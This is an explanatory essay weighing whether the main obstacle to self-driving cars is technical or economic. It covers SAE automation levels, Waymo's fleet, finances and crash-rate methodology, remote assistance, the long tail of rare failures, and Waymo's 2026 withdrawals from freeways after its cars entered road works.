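# Is the Main Obstacle to Self-Driving Cars Technical or Economic?

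## What would make the obstacle technical, and what would make it economic?

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in traffic, with or without a person ready to correct it. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, and since 2020 the public has been able to ride in cars with nobody at the wheel. The largest American service belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver) give more than half a million rides a week. Yet robotaxis lose money and serve only parts of the cities they operate in, and in November 2026 Waymo withdrew its robotaxis from freeways after some of them drove into road works.

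The obstacle is technical if the software cannot yet drive well enough in enough places. It is economic if the software is good enough but the cars and their support staff cost more than riders will pay. In that case, cheaper parts and bigger fleets should spread the cars from city to city. Cheaper parts will not help much with a technical obstacle until somebody finds a better way to make the software drive.

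### What the automation levels measure

Most of the industry uses a scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. It runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, a car that could drive anywhere a person could, and the dispute concerns the levels in between. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the human watches constantly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold for its ordinary cars, is a Level 2 system despite its name. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At Level 4, the car needs no human within set conditions, and Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known example.

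The automation levels grade who is responsible for the driving, though people often read them as a measure of skill. A Level 2 Tesla will attempt almost any American road, while a Level 4 Waymo car stays inside its mapped area. Going from Level 2 to Level 4 on a given street may require no new manoeuvres, but the car must make errors so rarely that nobody has to sit there to catch them.

The "set conditions" of Level 4 are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system, known as its operating domain or, among engineers, its "operational design domain". Domains vary considerably in size, even within one company. According to Bloomberg figures cited in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), Waymo covers 350 square miles around Phoenix, 50 in Dallas, and a little over 120 in Los Angeles, in a county of about 4,000. A domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did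 when it stopped driving on freeways.

Within its domain, the car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Deng and He explain in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026) that Waymo and the large Chinese operators combine lidar, cameras and radar with detailed maps. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way and works better in rain and fog, while cameras detect the colour of traffic lights. The software uses these signals to identify what surrounds the car, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead who is drifting left. It then predicts where each road user may go over the next few seconds, compares the paths the car could take, and picks one that is legal and unlikely to cross anyone else's. Errors early in this process affect the later steps. If the software mistakes a row of traffic cones for litter, the car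 will drive into the road works even if the planning that follows is faultless.

When a robotaxi's software cannot settle on a plan, the car can call for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises or directs it. The helper looks at the camera pictures and might confirm that a street is closed or mark a path around a parked lorry. The car's own software still steers and brakes, whereas in remote driving a person at a distant wheel controls the car in real time.

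### From 2009 to late 2026

Google began its self-driving project in January 2009 and had spent $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015. Around then, companies started to announce dates for self-driving cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2015 that full autonomy was about two years away. In August 2016, Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors spoke in late 2017 of a commercial robotaxi service in 2019. Google's project, which became a separate company called Waymo in December 2016, arranged for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in March 2018 and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans two months later.

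None of this happened on time, and some of it never happened. Ford's car did not appear. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, opened its driverless cars to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, an employee who watches the system and can intervene. It began running a few cars without monitors in January 2026. Waymo came closest, opening a service without safety monitors to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. But DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) that Waymo's whole fleet was 4,000 cars in October 2026. That is about a twentieth of the number the company had lined up eight years before.

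Some companies left altogether. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the developer they had both backed, in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Over the same period, Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state filings reported in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationwide is probably too high. Herger attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the roughly 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the filings show 1.53 million for all of California, where Waymo has more than 2,100 cars. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those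 in California, the national figure would be closer to 2.7 million a month, or a little over 600,000 a week.

Counts of Waymo's cities differ, mostly because people count different things. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 in September 2026. Herger's text gives 13 metropolitan areas, the table below it lists 14, and a note adds that there are 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. By the end of October, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gave 15 cities. Las Vegas, which is missing from Herger's September table, had service by November and may be the addition.

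Opening dates are also ambiguous, because Waymo usually admits people from a waiting list first and everyone else months later. According to Waymo's *From the road* series (2026), Dallas opened to people on the waiting list in February and to everyone on August 4, while San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14. A count of cities where any visitor can hail a car will therefore be lower than a count of all cities with paying riders.

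China has services of comparable size. Deng and He put Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the technology company Baidu, at 17 million rides by November 2025. Three months later, Waymo (2026) claimed 20 million lifetime rides.

Waymo's losses are harder to establish because Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately. Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A year earlier, the quarterly loss was $1.43 billion. Investors have still kept funding Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

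### Technical, economic, and a third kind

An obstacle is technical when no one can yet do a driving task safely enough at any price. For example, if no existing combination of sensors and software can take an unsupervised car over an icy mountain pass, a rich company can't do it either. Much of the argument that the main obstacle is technical rests on what engineers call the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most remaining failures, such as a power line across the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

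An obstacle is economic when self-driving cars can drive safely enough, but not at a cost that buyers or investors will cover. A small town with wide streets and mild weather may be easy to drive in but have too few riders to pay for a depot.

Both definitions apply to a particular task in a particular place, so the answer can be "technical" for road works on a freeway and "economic" for the small town. Both also depend on what counts as "safely enough". Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, and someone who asks only that a car beat the average driver will consider some tasks solved that a stricter regulator considers open. Somebody currently covers Waymo's losses, so under the second definition they are not an obstacle by themselves. They could become one if, for example, nobody would pay for expansion into the next suburb or the next funding round failed.

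Law and public trust form a third kind of obstacle. In this case the car can do the task at an acceptable cost, but a government forbids it or people refuse to have it. Laws vary by country. Deng and He describe a 2021 German law that allows Level 4 vehicles in specified areas, a 2024 British act that sets up a national system of authorisation and liability, and city-by-city permits in China. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while the states decide who may test cars and carry passengers. A company can therefore have a car that it may operate in Phoenix but not in another state.

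Trust is harder to measure. Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in Chinese cities. Some were anxious about having no control, while others thought the cars safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law. Everyone in that group had already chosen to ride, and the oldest was 29, so the interviews are little guide to people who avoid robotaxis. There may be many such people, since only 13 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. To avoid a backlash, Dara Khosrowshahi, who runs the ride-hailing company Uber, wants robotaxis to spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, as Yildirim reports in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (2026).

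### Three tests

Definitions do not sort cases unaided, because companies seldom explain candidly why they have stayed out of a place. Three tests help.

The obstacle is economic if more money would remove it without a new invention. The money has to be spent on what is already available, such as cars, sensors, maps and staff. If it could also fund research, every obstacle would count as economic, since enough research spending might produce almost any invention. Fleet size is a clear example of an economic obstacle. DiMauro reports that Waymo intends to use part of its new loan to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Adding those cars requires no new invention.

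If a fault returns after a company has paid to fix it, the company probably lacks a method and not just a budget. Waymo's freeway service is a recent example. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled its cars over their handling of construction zones. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and it later resumed the rides, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5 three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

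The law alone does not explain the suspension, because the regulator's order applied only in California. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and no Californian rule required that. The company may have wanted to act before regulators elsewhere did, but more probably it did not trust the cars near road works either. It was not short of funds, having raised $16 billion nine months before the November incidents.

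A fault that returns after a repair is still weaker evidence than it looks. A fix that prevents nine incursions in ten will leave some incidents in a fleet that drives millions of miles, and a growing fleet can have as many as before. Comparing incursions per mile driven past work zones, before and after the repair, would be more informative. Six months is also a short time in which to conclude that known methods can't solve a problem.

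**Do companies come back when costs fall?** A company that left because of expense should return once sensors and vehicles get cheaper, even if the software is no better, but lower costs alone should not bring back a company that left because its cars could not drive safely. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now expects to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years. By August 2026 passengers could book them through its app in seven cities. This fits the economic answer only loosely, because Uber has returned as a buyer and a booking service, and Waymo's system does the driving in Austin and Atlanta. The software also improved while Uber was away, so its return might be a response to better driving as much as to lower cost. The test works best when only the cost or only the software has changed. Lidar gives a partial example. Waymo had cut the cost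 of its units by about 90 per cent by 2017, but Argo AI and Cruise closed after that, so cheap lidar was evidently not enough to keep developers in the business.

### When money stands in for software

Leaving the freeways did, in a sense, solve Waymo's problem with freeway work zones, but it made trips longer and left each car with fewer fares per day. Operators often make this kind of trade. They add a second type of sensor because the first misses things in fog, keep a safety monitor aboard, or confine the cars to streets they have mapped in detail. Each measure makes up for something the software does badly, at a cost in hardware, wages or lost fares. Conversely, a company that saves money on sensors may end up with a car that misses pedestrians at night, which looks from outside like a failure of technology.

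Suppose a robotaxi is safe only with one remote helper for every two vehicles. If a helper costs $30 an hour, each car's share is $15 an hour. If each car covers 15 miles with a passenger aboard every hour, that share is $1.00 per passenger mile. If the vehicle, charging, cleaning and insurance add $1.80, the cost per passenger mile (the full cost of running the service divided by the miles driven with a passenger aboard) is $2.80. At a fare of $2.50 a mile, the operator loses 30 cents per passenger mile.

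By the definitions above, this obstacle is economic. The car carries people safely, and the only problem is that the service costs too much to run. A slightly higher fare, a cheaper vehicle or better software would fix that. If better software let one helper look after three cars, the cost would drop to about $2.47 and the service would just make money. At twenty cars per helper, the cost would be $1.90. But the operator pays for all those helpers only because the software cannot manage alone, and nobody in the example can make a car drive this city without frequent help at any price. The obstacle is therefore economic if the task is to carry people safely with helpers, and technical if the task is to drive without frequent help.

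The answer also depends on whether a car can wait safely for help. Suppose one helper covers two cars, each car needs help a tenth of the time, and they get into difficulty independently. Both will then need the helper at once about 1 per cent of the time. If the second car can stop somewhere safe and wait, the passenger loses a few minutes, and the operator can weigh that delay against the wage of another helper. If it can't wait safely, each car needs its own helper, and the saving on drivers disappears until the software improves.

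## What is the argument that cost, not technology, holds self-driving cars back?

In the 2010s many companies and investors took it for granted that robotaxis would make money as soon as engineers got them to work. According to Autonocast's *Ashley Nunes on Robotaxi Economics*, a podcast episode, people saw a technological problem and presumed that the economics would be easy. The rival argument is that the engineers have largely done their part and that money is now the problem. It runs as follows:

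1. Driverless cars already carry paying passengers on public roads.
2. When they fail, they fail for many separate reasons, so there is no single ability that they all lack.
3. Engineers can fix each of these failures if they put in the effort.
4. The limits that remain, such as having to map each new city, are things a company can pay to remove.
5. The speed at which the cars spread therefore depends on money.

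Supporters of the argument tend to defend only some of these steps, and its critics accept more of them than one might expect.

### Who makes the argument

Ashley Nunes, then a researcher at MIT, and Kristen Hernandez made an early argument about cost in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019. Carmakers were counting on fares of $1 a mile or less to attract large numbers of riders. But Nunes and Hernandez found that a San Francisco robotaxi would cost about three times as much per mile as owning an older car, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). Nunes told the Guardian that "no one wants to talk about the cost" (quoted in MIT News).

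Nunes's work suggests that cost would hold robotaxis back even if they drove perfectly. It leaves open whether technology is also holding them back. No driverless service was open to the general public in 2019, so Nunes could hardly have been arguing that the technology was ready. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles the Challenging Economics of Autonomous Taxis* framed the question as whether robotaxis would make money, "technological challenges aside".

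The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped* that the open questions were mainly about business models. Waymo served only San Francisco and Phoenix at the time, but people could already take a driverless taxi from downtown Phoenix to the airport. Its software relied on detailed local maps, so the company had to spend a lot in each new city before earning any fares. Yglesias also considered regulation a significant obstacle, because Waymo needed permission for each expansion and a single death might set off a backlash. He conceded that driving is "not a solved problem" and guessed that Waymo was avoiding cold cities because of snow and ice.

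Yglesias's boldest claim is that no technical problem kept Waymo off the freeways. He argues that freeway driving is easier despite the higher speeds, because there are no cyclists, double-parked lorries or pedestrians crossing mid-block, and that regulators wanted Waymo to prove itself at low speed first. Waymo later began driving on freeways, then stopped because its cars kept entering road works. Yglesias may still be right about ordinary freeway driving, but a road that is easy on average can still have rare stretches that are very hard.

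Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, wrote in 2026 that the technology had "crossed key thresholds". It estimates that starting a commercial service in a new American city takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million, with most of the money going to software, connectivity and mapping. BCG sells advice, and it ends with recommendations for robotaxi operators, carmakers and public agencies, all potential clients. It suits that business to find that the cars work and that what remains is planning and patient investment. BCG is also less certain than its phrase about thresholds suggests. It writes of "technological hurdles" still to overcome, and it lists favourable weather and simple street layouts among the things that make a city suitable, though neither would matter much if the cars could drive anywhere.

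BCG's figures also weaken the favourite example of a limit that money can remove, the price of entering a new city. At $30 million each, fifty more cities would cost $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of what Waymo raised in February 2026, so that price can't explain why Waymo is in about 15 cities and not 65. Other costs might explain it, since BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even, and Waymo has 4,000. But Waymo may also be expanding slowly because it is waiting for permits or does not yet trust its cars in harder places.

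### Are the cars really driverless?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, disputes the premise that the technology already works. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions with dates attached, and he has graded them every year since. He argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that companies promised cars that would need no human help, but that Waymo's cars still need it. Customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

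Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar point in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the cars still rely on a person, who has been moved to where passengers can't see them. He also said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system. The companies do not publish how often their cars ask for help. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that people believe it happens every few miles, but this is not a measured figure.

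During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars requested human help faster than staff could provide it. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm the decision, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Staffing estimates that assume each car needs help independently of the others are too low when hundreds need it at once for the same reason.

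Waymo responded with a software update that alerts its cars to power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Brooks thinks Waymo removed a safety check because it had too few people to operate it. The update is also a fair example of engineers finding and fixing a specific fault. Brooks says Waymo's cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams on July 4, 2026. Those jams happened among crowds heading for fireworks, so they don't show that the fix failed.

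Whichever reading is right, Brooks's objection is weak evidence that the obstacle is technical. Brooks expects the industry's success to depend on the rate of human intervention, "as that will determine profitability", which is an economic measure. The cars also have a good safety record with this help. Over 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo (2026) counted 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The cars are driverless if the word means that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving.

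### Many faults or one?

The claim that failures have many separate causes gets some support from Waymo. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said there was no "one silver bullet" for safe autonomy, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios adds that this view suits Waymo, because slow, difficult progress favours the company that started first.

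Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company corrects its software's driving. An automated critic searches the driving records for poor behaviour. Engineers gather and label similar cases, retrain the software on them, test it in simulation and put it through a safety review. The company says this cycle lets it work through the long tail of rare situations systematically. If so, engineers can address each failure with a known process, and a bigger budget should let them address more failures.

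But failures that look unrelated may have a common cause. In late 2025 Brooks watched an empty Waymo car come down a steep San Francisco street towards a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. Brooks walked at the car to make it back up, but it tried to squeeze past twice more before turning round, probably with remote help. Like a car that enters a closed freeway lane, it failed in a situation that a person would probably have understood without having seen that exact scene before.

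This is the central point of Strange Cosmos' late 2025 essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. It quotes a 2021 talk in which Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice-president, said that making machine learning robust where it has almost no examples was "still an open research problem." If that is still true, the cars do lack one particular ability, and engineers who repair one failure after another are not fixing the underlying cause.

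Anguelov's remark is five years old. Waymo has since added a model that interprets images and text together, trained with Google's Gemini, to help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo finds the model good at reasoning about a scene but too slow to control the car and weak at judging space, so a faster system does the driving. Patel suggested to Karpathy that models of this kind now supply the common sense that self-driving teams spent years trying to build. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because the models still made mistakes and had many gaps. The dispute is about how fast those gaps are closing, and a judgment from 2021 or even 2025 may be out of date.

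The essay's other evidence is weaker. It argues that if driving were solved, Waymo would have far more than 2,000 cars, and Cruise, Uber and others would not have given up, but high costs would also lead to small fleets and closures. Karpathy, the essay's main authority, says in a passage it reprints that Waymo has few cars because they are "not economical". Waymo's fleet has also doubled since August 2025, when it had 2,000 cars.

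### The long tail in numbers

Karpathy explains the slow progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten and takes about as much work as the last.

Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and the target is once every 10 million. The number of equal efforts is the base-10 logarithm of the improvement:

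log₁₀(10,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 4

Over 10 million miles, the original car fails 10,000 times. The first effort cuts that to 1,000, and the next three cut it to 100, 10 and then 1. Each effort costs the same, but the first prevents 9,000 failures and the last prevents nine. Demonstrations mislead people because even the original car would complete ten miles without a failure about 99 times in 100. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was close.

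Karpathy guessed that Tesla's team got through two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that pace, four nines would take roughly seven to ten years.

This can be read as an economic limit. If every nine costs the same, the total is finite, and a company with enough money and patience can pay it. The last nine would then cost as much as the first but prevent far fewer failures, so investors may not want to fund it. It can equally be read as a technical limit, because no car meets the target until the fourth effort is finished, and nobody can buy one today at any price. Which reading is right depends on whether any of the four efforts requires an invention.

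The assumption that each nine takes equal effort matters a great deal here, and Karpathy offers it as an impression from experience, not a measurement. If engineers repair causes of failure one at a time, starting with the most common, and each cause is half as common as the one before it, every three or four repairs cut the remaining failures about tenfold. The effort per nine then stays roughly constant. But the causes might become rarer more slowly, so that the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as common. A team that had repaired 10 causes would then have to repair about 100 in total to cut the remaining failures tenfold, about 1,000 to do it again, and about 100,000 to do it four times.

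No budget would cover that for long. The team would need software that can handle unfamiliar situations in general, which is Anguelov's open research problem. So the economic explanation of the long tail holds only if fixes for one rare situation also help with others. Waymo's quick progress through new cities is some evidence that they do, although its repeated trouble with road works suggests they don't always.

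The number of nines needed also depends on the target. In the interview, Patel put human drivers at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles would need only 2.6 more nines to match that. Fleet growth raises the number needed. If each car drives as much as before, Waymo will need about 0.7 of a nine to keep the number of incidents level through its planned fivefold expansion.

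### Work that money can't hurry

Even if every failure had an affordable fix, cost might not determine how fast self-driving improves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare self-driving with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop. Better driving software lets a company operate in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. AlphaZero finished its loop within hours because losing a game harms nobody, while self-driving took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the previous one.

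The amount of driving needed to observe rare failures supports the argument that cost is the main obstacle. To observe ten failures, a company needs about 10,000 miles of driving if they occur once per 1,000 miles, but about 100 million miles if they occur once per 10 million. A very rich company could gather those miles quickly by putting 100,000 barely tested cars on the road, but other road users would bear the risk.

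Simulation partly gets around this. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, with traffic that reacts to its car. But the company also writes that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because they reveal situations that simulations and human supervisors hide. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it has the most such miles, but the claim agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. More money can buy more cars and computing, but the company must still wait to learn whether each expansion was safe.

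Brooks's forecasts are based on a similar view that complicated machines spread slowly. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. That still looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027. But Brooks expected Waymo to end 2026 with ten cities, and it had more than that by September. In 2018 Brooks also ruled out a service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely in any major city before 2032. By January 2025 Brooks had conceded that Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, though with people helping behind the scenes.

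### A weak claim and a strong one

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the weak claim that no single barrier blocks all driving with the strong claim that no technical barrier remains anywhere people want to go. Karpathy could accept the weak claim and still call self-driving "nowhere near done", because he would consider it finished only when people no longer need a driving licence.

The weak claim would be false if remote staff were steering the cars for much of each trip, because the software would then not be doing the driving anywhere. It would also be doubtful if serious failures in every city came from one missing ability and the failure rate per mile did not fall however much companies spent. Waymo's crash record makes both unlikely. An inability to handle unfamiliar scenes may explain many of the remaining failures, but it has not stopped the cars from driving millions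 of miles a week.

The strong claim is much easier to refute, because it takes only one example of a task that riders would pay for and regulators would allow, but at which well-funded companies keep failing. Freeway road works are the best candidate so far. Snow may be another, since Waymo still described it as a challenge in October 2025, according to Strange Cosmos. Road works would be a much weaker counterexample if Waymo returned to the freeways and its cars reliably kept out of closed lanes, as would snow after a winter of normal service in a snowy city.

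The conclusion that money determines the timing requires more than the weak claim but less than the strong one. It can hold even if a few tasks remain unsolved, as long as companies could expand quickly without solving them. For example, a robotaxi service limited to city streets might still have enough riders for 20,000 cars. But if riders want to take the freeway to the airport or travel when it snows, the unsolved tasks will limit how many fares the company can earn, and more money for cars will not be enough for it to expand quickly.

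## How well do driverless cars drive, and where do they still fail?

Most public evidence on how well driverless cars drive is about Waymo, which has covered the most miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do on city streets. They have repeatedly driven into road works on freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways twice in 2026.

### The crash record

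By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes causing an injury over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had about 180, which is 82 per cent fewer. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

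| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar from city to city, but the human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo estimates that baseline.

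Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. They do least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In some of them, another driver will have run into the robotaxi, which its software can only partly prevent.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California state filings for July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. That is about nine times its injury rate, because California counts any contact, however slight. The rate was about 10 per million miles in the previous quarter. Some of the improvement might come from the cars driving more miles empty, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29 per cent.

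### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Robotaxi companies must report even minor scrapes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes and at least 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is. To avoid this, Waymo compares only crashes with outcomes that appear in both sets of records, such as an injury or an inflated airbag.

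To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, it starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, and leaves out freeways.

Waymo then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has crashed just as often as each of them, but counting crashes would make it look twice as bad.

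The next step adjusts the human crash rate for where in a county the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If human drivers do a quarter of their driving downtown, their county average is three. If robotaxis do three-quarters of theirs downtown, human drivers with the same split would average five, which is the fairer baseline.

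Finally, Waymo corrects the injury figure for crashes that the police never heard about. If they record only 68 of every 100, dividing by 0.68 gives the full number. The baseline of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles therefore corresponds to about 2.56 in police records. The reduction is:

(3.77 − 0.67) ÷ 3.77 = 82 per cent

Waymo does not correct its human baselines for unreported crashes when it compares serious injuries or airbag deployments. The police probably miss some of these crashes too, so the baselines may be slightly too low, which would understate Waymo's advantage.

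The method comes from papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The latest, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo chose this baseline and has an interest in a flattering one. But it bases its crash counts on public federal reports and offers its mileage and baseline figures for download, so outsiders can test how much each choice matters. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Leaving out San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes, would give about 73 per cent. Leaving out both the correction and San Francisco would still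 give about 60 per cent. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers on this measure only if the baseline were more than five times too high.

The baseline also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo replies that these drivers are part of the traffic its cars join, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate a separate rate for sober drivers or taxi drivers. That is a good reason to use the average driver to estimate the effect on a city's roads, but a passenger who chooses a robotaxi over a sober, experienced taxi driver probably reduces their risk by less than the headline figure.

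Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record does not show how well the cars would drive in a Chicago winter. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide. It does this because police records don't count such crashes against human drivers either.

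In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, notes that the software keeps changing. Many of the miles in Waymo's total come from versions no longer in use. Waymo's results have held steady through those changes, which is the best reply to this concern. The company reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes in each of its updates at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles.

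A large recent decline in safety would show up in Waymo's cumulative figures, though a small one might not. If Waymo used the same baseline for its last two updates, its cars must have had roughly 80 to 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers between April and June 2026 alone. Recent versions are therefore about as good as earlier ones in ordinary driving. A new version could still have a dangerous fault that occurs too rarely to change the average.

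Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a confident comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance. Serious injuries are the nearest substitute. Waymo had only three crashes that caused them, which may have been partly luck. But so few would be unlikely if the true average over that distance were above about nine, and even nine would be some 85 per cent below the baseline.

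Results for a single city are much less certain. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But human drivers with that average would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time. Atlanta's injury figures are better evidence that the software works in a new city, because minor injuries happen often enough to compare.

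None of this settles how the cars compare with people on freeways, which the human baseline excludes.

### Two withdrawals from the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing. It eventually offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

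On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo describes the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form a manufacturer files to report a safety defect. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures and responded to them.

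On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," Elliot Slade, a passenger, told The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. For example, a car might steer through a line of cones to avoid a merging lorry.

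Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could then drive on freeways without a human. The recall was a software update, so nobody had to take the cars to a garage. Waymo began sending it out on June 16, and every car that could drive without a human had it by June 29. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected signs that the car was in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

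Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but Sataua and Hubbard both put the return in late July. Both dates could be right if the first drives carried no public passengers.

The fault recurred in the autumn, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The entries on Route 101 and the attempt to pass the highway patrol, which led to California's ban, happened during this period.

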